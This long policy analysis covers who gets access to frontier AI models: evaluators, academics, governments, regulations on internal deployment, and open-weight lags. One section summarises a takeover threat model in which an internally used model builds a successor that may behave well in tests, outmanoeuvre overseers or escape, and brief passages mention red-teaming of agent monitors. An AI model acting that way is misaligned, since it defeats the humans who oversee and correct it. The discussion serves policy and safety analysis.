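Independent evaluators have better access than most outside users, but only because developers choose to give it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they got days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. The article also cites rising compute costs as a cause. A developer short of chips has to take the compute for outside testing from customers or its own research, though the amounts are probably small.

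Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the testing nonprofit METR, told Axios that because developers provide access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this dependence explains the short testing periods and limited connections. If so, more chips wouldn't help unless developers chose to share them.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can be more generous. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR both the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, let METR read the model's raw reasoning, and told METR about incidents from in-house use of the model (METR, 2026). No paying customer gets this much access, and OpenAI provided it while only about 20 organisations were allowed to use the model at all.

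As conditions of access, METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its report. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

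Such agreements also make the access gap hard to measure. In the comments on Nardo's post, someone from METR wasn't sure how much staff could reveal about their access. Nardo thought there was a case for keeping quiet, since a developer might be less willing to help one group if dozens of others then asked for the same. Another commenter replied that developers can easily turn down such requests, and that safety groups shouldn't hold back from complaining in public. If evaluators keep quiet, other outside users can't tell whether a developer has refused them access that it gives to others.

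### Free access for academics

OpenAI has been giving academics more access, which is evidence against a general withdrawal. In July 2026 it launched a programme to offer 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT. By August 10 it had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). It decided to start with 10,000 places and fill them by lottery. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced that the programme's target had doubled to 200,000 people and offered 50,000 new grants, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators.

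The programme is cheap for OpenAI. Participants get ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month, so 200,000 subscriptions would be worth $48 million a year at full price. That is about 0.1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The programme may also bring in paying customers later, as free software for students often does. A developer could afford a programme like this even if it were moving most of its chips to research.

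A free subscription is still valuable to an academic without a grant budget. OpenAI says participants can use its frontier models, but GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, is part of its more expensive plans, so participants may not get as much use of it as they need. A Plus subscription suits a historian who wants help with a set of documents better than an economist who needs to run a model on a million survey answers. The economist's task usually requires paying for the API.

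## What governments can use and what they can see

A government has two separate interests in a developer's strongest models. Its analysts may want to use them, for instance to forecast unemployment or compare pension reforms. Its officials need to know what developers are running in-house, because those models may be dangerous and because they show how fast AI is advancing. If a developer stops releasing models, the analysts have to keep using older ones, and the officials have to rely on the developer for information about the new ones because outsiders can't test them.

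A government can know what models a developer has without being able to use them, or the reverse. Its security agency might test an unreleased model for a month while its finance ministry has no permission to use it. A ministry with a generous contract for the best model on sale may not know that the developer has a better one.

### Why a developer would supply a government

A developer has more reason to keep supplying governments than nonprofits. Governments sign large contracts and control exports, and their security agencies have information about threats that developers want. Their analysts also need little compute. At November's list prices, a thousand research runs like the one Parekh described at Anthropic would cost a ministry about $1.25 million a year. A developer could provide those runs even while moving most of its chips to internal research.

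A big customer can also punish a developer. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* a legal fight that the US Department of Defense has waged against Anthropic since February 2026. The two sides had clashed over a contract for classified systems, and the administration wants to label the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. However, a department that shuts out a developer also loses access to that developer's models.

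### The US executive order

The main US arrangement for early access comes from the executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model that is still in development.
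2. A developer may give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which usually comes before its public release. PPC Land, like many news reports, counts them back from the public release instead. OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the public did, so on a similar schedule officials could have a model for up to 43 days before its public release.

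All of this is for cybersecurity. A separate provision directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A hospital could use one to look for security flaws in its network. But the order doesn't give a federal labour economist access to a strong model to forecast employment. The economist's department has to buy access, as a nonprofit would, though probably with a bigger budget.

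The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the order encourages early access without requiring it and expressly disclaims any licensing system. But cooperating didn't protect Anthropic from the export controls of June 12. The company had already given the government a preview of its new model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026). Earlier controls had mostly covered chips, computing hardware and access to compute. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later, OpenAI knew that refusing might lead to similar controls.

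Officials also seem to be taking over the choice of partners from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models early. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also quotes a White House official denying that the administration approves releases. Both could be true, since the government could choose the early users without formally approving the release.

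Outsiders can't check because the government has kept the details secret. It finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the withheld records total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated July 31.

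Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unknown which models are covered and whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In his Center for American Progress article, Conner warns that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a research institute that wanted early access wouldn't know what criteria it had to meet.

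The US government has mostly used its leverage to slow or narrow releases. Export controls can stop a developer from supplying foreigners, but neither they nor the order would stop it from keeping a model in-house to save compute. Procurement would help more, because a contract can guarantee capacity. To protect analysts from a withdrawal, though, the contract would have to cover future models as well as those already on sale.

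### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is a well-regarded testing agency, but it relies on developers' goodwill, and only new legislation could give Britain the power to make them cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers benefit from testing too. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters, then strengthened the filters using the weaknesses the testers found.

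That goodwill turned out to depend on Washington in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It did so "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

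The companies didn't object. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian report that cites Politico, says Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the request may not explain both cases.

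The administration soon dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the first press report of the request and the first report of the reversal, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter. A delay of about that length does little harm to research, but it could take up most of the time available for testing a model before release.

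The European Commission got access by negotiating with Anthropic. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement to use Mythos on June 1, 55 days after Anthropic opened the model to its first large group of partners. The size of Europe's market and the Commission's role in enforcing the EU's AI Act presumably helped, and few other governments have as much leverage.

### Countries without a frontier developer

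Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a testing agency that developers value. Their ministries buy access on the same terms as businesses, and the June export order showed that the US government can cut it off. A ministry in Nairobi or Tokyo that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access on June 12 and would have had no say in when it returned.

American customers lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. This happened to help foreign governments, because it gave US businesses a reason to want the ban lifted quickly. If Anthropic learns to check nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and there would be less pressure to lift it.

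During the June ban, customers could switch to Opus 4.8. But if the US government restricted every strong American model, foreign ministries would have to use open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

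That is the distance from the models on sale. If developers' staff were using models six months ahead of those, a ministry with only open-weight models would be 10 to 13 months behind the staff. This would matter most to a ministry negotiating with a government that had the newest models. (These figures come from hacking tests, and the gap may be different for policy analysis.)

| | United States | United Kingdom | Countries with no frontier developer |
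|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of leverage | Contracts, export controls, security information | Expertise in testing | Few or none |
| Access before release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | By agreement with developers | Rare |
| Access for ordinary analysis | Purchase | Purchase | Purchase |
| Exposure to US export controls | Can lose access if a developer cuts off everyone | Yes | Yes |

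### Why tests before release miss some models

Most of these arrangements depend on a planned release. Britain's institute tests models before developers deploy them, and the US order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to partners. If a developer never plans to release a model, neither testing period begins. Anthropic had no planned release for Model 2, though it could still have volunteered the model for testing.

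A release also gives officials information they don't have to request. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the signals that a released model produces, including user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. A model used only in-house produces none of these. Officials may not know it exists, in which case they can't ask to test it.

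Yet in-house models can be riskier than released ones. Kwon and Casper note that staff can give in-house models permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as launching training runs or changing experimental code. They contrast AI development with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

The public may also see less of what governments learn. In June the Trump administration reportedly told a testing body affiliated with the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Forecasters and foreign governments that relied on such reports can no longer read them, though officials still can.

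### Internal use under California and New York law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both deal with internal use explicitly. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers. Kwon and Casper find that the two laws are nearly identical on this subject. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer owes the public a transparency report only when it lets outsiders use a model. Separate provisions require large developers to:

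- publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- send regulators a confidential summary of their assessments of internal risk every quarter

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of such rules into three gaps. The first is unclear scope, because neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many staff use a model, how long they have used it or how much of the company's work depends on it, and developers can choose the reading that suits them. RAISE also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

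The second gap is that disclosures can lag behind changes to a model. A developer might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and connect it to more internal tools. The model could be far more capable by March, but if the developer judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

Third, regulators can't check what developers tell them, because they receive summaries rather than test results or incident logs. RAISE does require large developers to register every two years, so New York will know which companies to watch. California has no register, but it protects employees who report risks, which RAISE doesn't. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand a model's code, training data and parameters. Kwon and Casper object that officials would first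 have to know whom to ask, and that the ban used to enforce the act would cover only models released outside the company.

If Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 extensively in 2026, these rules required the company to cover the model's risks in its quarterly summary to California, even if it never sold the model. But a summary of catastrophic risk doesn't have to include how much the model speeds up research or how many chips it uses. As Kwon and Casper describe these laws, none requires a developer to report how it divides its compute between customers and itself.

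### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act doesn't use the term "internal deployment", so whether it applies depends on how its articles are read together. Kwon and Casper think it probably does. The Act covers providers that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use", and a company that gives its researchers an AI agent seems to be doing that.

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, and its rules for models apply when a company places a model "on the market". Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage under which a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent with access to a company's code and chips would be such a system.

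Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote Apollo Research's primer on internal deployment, is more cautious. His *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) calls the matter "an open question", sets out several routes by which the Act might apply, and tests them against two exceptions.

The exception in Article 2(6) covers systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read it narrowly, as protecting, for example, a model built to study how models fail, but not the use of AI to speed up the development of a commercial product. Pistillo treats the exception as especially complex. A developer could argue that its research agents are used only for science. This argument would be stronger for a model like Model 2, which the developer never meant to sell, than for Fable.

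Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper say the exclusion stops applying once staff use the system for real work. But a developer might reply that an agent running experiments on next year's model is part of the research on that model, which isn't yet in service. Pistillo suggests that the scope rules and the two exceptions can be read as complementary, so a court wouldn't necessarily have to choose between them.

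Kwon and Casper's reading concerns systems that a company uses inside the EU, so it might not cover a developer that runs its research agents only in California. One route Pistillo examines is a rule for systems whose output is used in the EU. That rule might apply if code or training data produced by an agent ended up in a model sold to Europeans, but this is a long chain of reasoning to rely on in court.

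Even if the Act applies, officials may learn little about a model kept in-house. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, requires a detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their use of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due too.

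| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to internal use | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Yes, with the same problem and a required link to New York | Probably, but disputed |
| Regular information for officials | Confidential quarterly risk summary | Confidential quarterly risk summary | Safety framework; detailed reports for models on the market |
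| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials can learn from an incident report that a model exists, but only after something has gone wrong.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the US government's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, and later gave them until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors could examine models that are never released, if their contracts allow it. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release, but that requirement alone wouldn't affect a model that stays in-house.

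### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what officials should ask for. They propose disclosures in four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how internal models differ from public ones |
| Usage | The tasks models do; how long they work without human direction |
| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts by staff to defeat it |
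| Governance | Banned uses; who has access |

The public would get high-level summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the sensitive details. Developers would report at least every 90 days, and sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

The list doesn't include the share of compute that a developer keeps for itself. The nearest item is the proportion of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, as opposed to other models that staff use. A developer that used 27,000 of its 30,000 internal inference chips for internally deployed models would report 90%. If it moved another 30,000 chips from serving customers to internal inference and divided them the same way, it would still report 90%.

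Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing a shift of compute towards internal use would encourage rivals to copy it and reveal business strategy. They suggest publishing only rough or normalised figures, or giving the exact ones to regulators in confidence. A regulator could use the confidential figures to spot a withdrawal of access, but it would have to ask for the split of compute between customers and in-house use, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposed.

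The paper's four priorities are the bad behaviour that developers watch for and how they would respond, the difference in capability between internal and public models, the safeguards on internal models, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Even the narrower question about inference isn't among them. This makes sense for a paper about safety, since a dangerous model can do harm with a small share of the chips.

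Officials would also need a way to verify the answers. Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent a recent joint risk assessment, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. One METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Both exercises depended on the companies' consent.

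The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to collect some of this information. Its plan would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### A forecast made from public models

Suppose a government agency wants to know when AI will be able to do a software task that takes a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours. The agency can test only public models, and the best internal model is six months ahead. METR's researchers found that the length of tasks that models can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a figure that Pistillo cites. If public models can now do 10-hour tasks, they need four more doublings, so the agency forecasts 28 months, but internal models will get there in 22.

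That error is easy to fix if the agency knows about the six-month lag, because it can subtract six months from its forecast. A growing lag causes a larger error. Suppose the best internal model was only two months ahead of the best public one a year ago. Internal models have since made 12 months of progress, but public models have made only eight, because developers now hold them back for longer. The agency would see a doubling time of 10.5 months instead of seven and conclude that AI progress was slowing down. It would forecast 42 months, when the true answer for internal models is still 22.

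Missing an acceleration would be worse for the agency. Suppose the lag has stayed at six months, but six months ago AI agents began to speed up research, and the doubling time of internal models fell to 3.5 months. Those models can now do tasks of about 33 hours and will reach 160 hours in eight months. Every public model dates from before the change, so the agency still forecasts that reaching 160 hours will take 28 months.

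| What happened inside the developer | Agency's forecast | When internal models get there |
|---|---|---|
| Steady six-month lead | 28 months | 22 months |
| Lead grew from two months to six over the past year | 42 months | 22 months |
| Steady six-month lead, but progress doubled in speed six months ago | 28 months | 8 months |

Real forecasters would have other evidence, such as research papers, company filings and leaks. In 2026 Anthropic warned investors that AI might soon speed up its research sharply. The agency could learn from these sources that something had changed, though probably not by how much.

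The agency lacks data on when developers' staff began using each model and how the models scored on the same tests, so using a better model for the analysis wouldn't help much. If developers reported both every 90 days, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for test scores, the agency's data would by now cover at least three months of the faster progress. California's confidential summaries wouldn't necessarily include either, and an agency in another country would have no right to see them.

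## Whether to keep public access, and what could replace it

A forecasting agency would make smaller errors if developers released their models sooner, but early releases also give hackers and rival developers strong models. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a late June 2026 post by a writer at the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), weighs these effects. It tentatively recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows down development and internal use.

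### The argument against delaying only the release

The author is mainly worried about an AI system taking control of the world, either for goals of its own or on behalf of a few people. The post describes how this might happen:

1. A developer starts using a new model internally. The model does AI research by itself, but the public can't use it.
2. The model helps to build a stronger successor.
3. The developer releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the developer puts it to work on research, and the cycle starts again.

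The author thinks that testing each model carefully and holding it back until it is safe would come too late, even though the takeover follows the release, because the successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which doesn't share human goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, although its descendants don't kill humanity until 2030.

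The author also doubts that people could keep such a model from the public for long. It might behave well in tests or outmanoeuvre the people withholding it. Competition would push the developer to release something so useful, and the model might escape or someone might steal it.

The delay widens the access gap. The public has less time to understand what AI can do, power concentrates in fewer hands, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models.

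The argument assumes that models will soon do most AI research and that bad goals will pass from one generation to the next. If people can find and correct bad goals in each new model, internal use matters less. A reader commented that a takeover is much more likely to start with a model used inside a developer than with a publicly released one. If so, the case against delaying only the release is stronger, because the delay would not reduce the larger risk.

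The post discusses delays for safety, but its reasoning is an even stronger argument against withdrawing access in order to free up compute. Moving customers' chips to internal research speeds that research up, which a safety delay does not do.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

In a footnote, the author proposes that if a model can fully or nearly automate AI research, its developer should release it before using it for that research. This would give a developer that wanted to automate its research a strong reason to finish the safeguards for public release quickly. If the rule had covered Claude Mythos, Anthropic would have had to release it 15 weeks earlier or wait 15 weeks before letting its researchers use it. By Anthropic's assessment, though, Mythos probably wasn't capable enough for the rule to apply.

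One difficulty is that a developer may not know whether a model can automate research until it has tried. The author accepts that internal use can help a developer judge a model's goals, but would prefer the developer to start with lower-stakes work.

A developer could also technically comply with the rule by charging $10,000 per million tokens or allowing each customer only a few requests a day. If it was short of chips, it would have a strong reason to do so. The rule would therefore have to specify how much capacity the developer must offer and at what price.

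### Misuse by outsiders

Public release makes a strong model available to people who want to build biological weapons or attack computer networks. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models "quite low", and its author would have released Mythos soon after training. The author concedes that delaying the first models that do pose a risk of catastrophe probably makes people safer for some weeks or months.

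The author finds the effect over one to five years unclear. Gradual releases show people what models can do and let many more defenders use them. The author thinks that biology is probably harder to defend than computer networks, but that developers can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that such refusals can hinder defenders considerably, since its filter also blocked the virology and toxicology that vaccine designers need.

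A developer could instead hold back every model for a long time, so that selected defenders always have a stronger model than attackers. The author thinks this might be the best policy against misuse, but it would take discipline and cost a lot of revenue. If a much stronger model later became public all at once, society might be unprepared.

Withholding a closed model from the public helps defenders only until an open-weight model catches up. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the fixes were published but before users received them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The delay helps only if defenders can use the closed model in the meantime, so giving it to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos,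 serves defenders better than keeping it entirely in-house.

### Help to rivals

Rival developers can use a public model for their own research or train their own models on its output. The author says this is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since it would speed up AI progress and narrow the leading developer's advantage. The author still guesses that the benefits are greater, and suggests that developers could block the use of their models for frontier AI development, as Anthropic has tried to do with Fable.

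Such a filter can also hinder the outside safety research that public release should help. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* complained that Fable blocked anything related to a model's main training run, even for toy models, though another commenter had no trouble with similar work.

A developer with a large lead can stop and fix a dangerous model without falling behind, but it also has more power over everyone else. Whether a smaller lead is bad depends on which of these one fears more, a dangerous model or a developer with too much power.

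### Delay as a first step

A delay that does harm by itself might still be worthwhile if it leads to limits on internal use or development. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* supported ending public access for this reason, as a step towards an eventual pause, while keeping access for safety organisations. The AI Futures post says this could well work in some circumstances, but that people who are relying on it should admit that they are, at least to themselves.

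Events in 2026 provide little evidence that restricting outside access slows development. In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and paused some of its development work, but the same worries about its models could explain both decisions. The US export order in June interrupted the use of Fable by customers and by Anthropic's foreign staff, but did not delay development.

The AI Futures Project also has a plan to slow development directly, called "Plan A". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI development. This would be much harder to achieve than a delayed release, but it would cover the models that developers use internally.

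The AI Futures post also suggests that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act may widen the gap by making release slower or more expensive. This applies only partly to the two state laws, which also require developers to assess the risks of extensive internal use. Legal liability for harm is a better example, because a model that never leaves the company is less likely to harm an outsider directly, so a developer could avoid many claims by not releasing it.

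### How far behind open-weight models are

If developers withdraw access, outside users can turn to open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

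*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, measuring the time since a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on another general index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

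Other tests show longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of the tasks models can complete.

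| Measured by | Period | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2) | 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
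| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The disagreement seems to arise partly because developers can see the questions on some tests in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

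A policy analyst's questions are usually new, so the private tests are probably the better guide. An institute that switched to open-weight models should expect to be six to ten months behind the best public models, rather than three or four.

An open-weight replacement would be further behind the models a developer's own staff use than behind the models it sells. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and its weights came out 148 days after Fable 5 first went on sale. But Anthropic's staff had been using a model of the same class as Fable 5 since February 24, more than eight months before Kimi's weights came out.

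### What open-weight models cost to run

Open-weight models usually cost less per token than closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens. At the developers' list prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The savings are smaller for the strongest models. In September, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one.

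Those prices are for using someone else's servers. Running the strongest models privately is expensive because they are large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", which presumably means about three trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 3,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 22 chips, which would require three eight-chip servers. At $3 per chip-hour, the servers would cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year if the institute ran them continuously.

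Few nonprofits would pay that much to answer a few dozen questions a day. They could instead rent the servers for a few hours, use a smaller model or buy tokens from a hosting company. A hosting company can also raise prices or shut down, but its customers can then use the same model through another host.

A general shortage of chips would make all of these options more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If developers moved chips from customers to research during such a shortage, many of those customers would switch at the same time to open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw, and bid up the price of running them.

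### Whether the lag would hold without new public models

Open-weight developers learn from the models they are trying to catch up with, so they could fall further behind if those models stayed in-house. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It considers whether smaller developers can make up for such a gap by inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods or training on the output of stronger models.

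Inventing better methods probably doesn't favour smaller developers, since large ones can run more experiments and pay researchers more, but copying methods does help them. Academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Smaller developers would have less to copy if large ones also stopped publishing what their new models could do.

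Not releasing a model would directly prevent other developers from training on its output. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's output lets a developer reach similar ability with several times less compute, though not ten times less. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. That many output tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost $160,000 at list price, so a high price alone wouldn't deter a rival developer.

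For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the leaders' effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. A developer with a tenth as much is then 12 months behind. If training on the leaders' output cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, the lag is about six months. Without that saving, the lag would return to 12 months, but only gradually, because the developer could keep learning from the last public models until its own were equally good.

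In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tried to stop other developers from copying its models in this way. Chinese developers then released little of note for two months, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site. Some people took this as proof that those developers depended on copying, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on October 24, was closer to the frontier than its predecessor. By Raschka's measure, the new model was 64 days behind, while Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out.

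This is weak evidence that open-weight developers can keep up without copying, because Moonshot might have used output it had collected earlier or output from other developers' models. How much Kimi K3 relied on copying is also disputed. The US government accused Moonshot of copying, but researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence.

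Nathan Lambert, the builder of open models who criticised Fable's hidden restriction, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that money will matter more than limits on copying. He also thinks closed developers have an advantage in data from people using coding agents at work. He expects Chinese developers to have trouble raising funds as early as the end of 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later.

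Open-weight developers may also stop publishing their models. If the leaders no longer sold their best models, a company with the next best one could charge much more for it and would have less reason to give it away. Governments could also restrict access. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though they had announced no policy. If they did restrict access, models that people had already downloaded would keep working, but users outside China would no longer get better ones from Chinese developers.

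### Access for selected organisations

A developer that no longer sells access to a model could still grant it to certain outside groups. In *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo lists more than a dozen kinds of group that might qualify, including evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers, academic laboratories and people working on defences against cyberattacks. Nardo leaves open whether most of the benefit would come from three to five organisations or from the whole list. Nearly all of them work on AI or its risks, so an institute that studies pensions would probably be left out.

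The developer decides which outside groups get its model, the US government has begun to influence that choice, and many groups would need a donor to pay. Any of the three could turn a group down because it disliked the group's conclusions.

Nardo asked senior staff at developers what outside groups could do to get access, and they recommended better security. A thief who stole a group's access keys could use a model the developer considered too dangerous to sell. But developers haven't published the standard they want, so a group could pay for an audit and then find that it needed something else. Another commenter was negotiating for compute and didn't know whether to choose a data centre in Europe or the United States, or whether a security certificate would help. Nardo prefers to deal with such obstacles as they arise.

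Developers may find it easier over time to provide security themselves. One commenter expects them to trust their own staff less as models become more capable, and so to build systems that stay safe even if a spy has an employee's access. Outside groups could then use the same systems. The commenter thinks the added risk would be small if these groups had a fifth as many users as the developer had staff.

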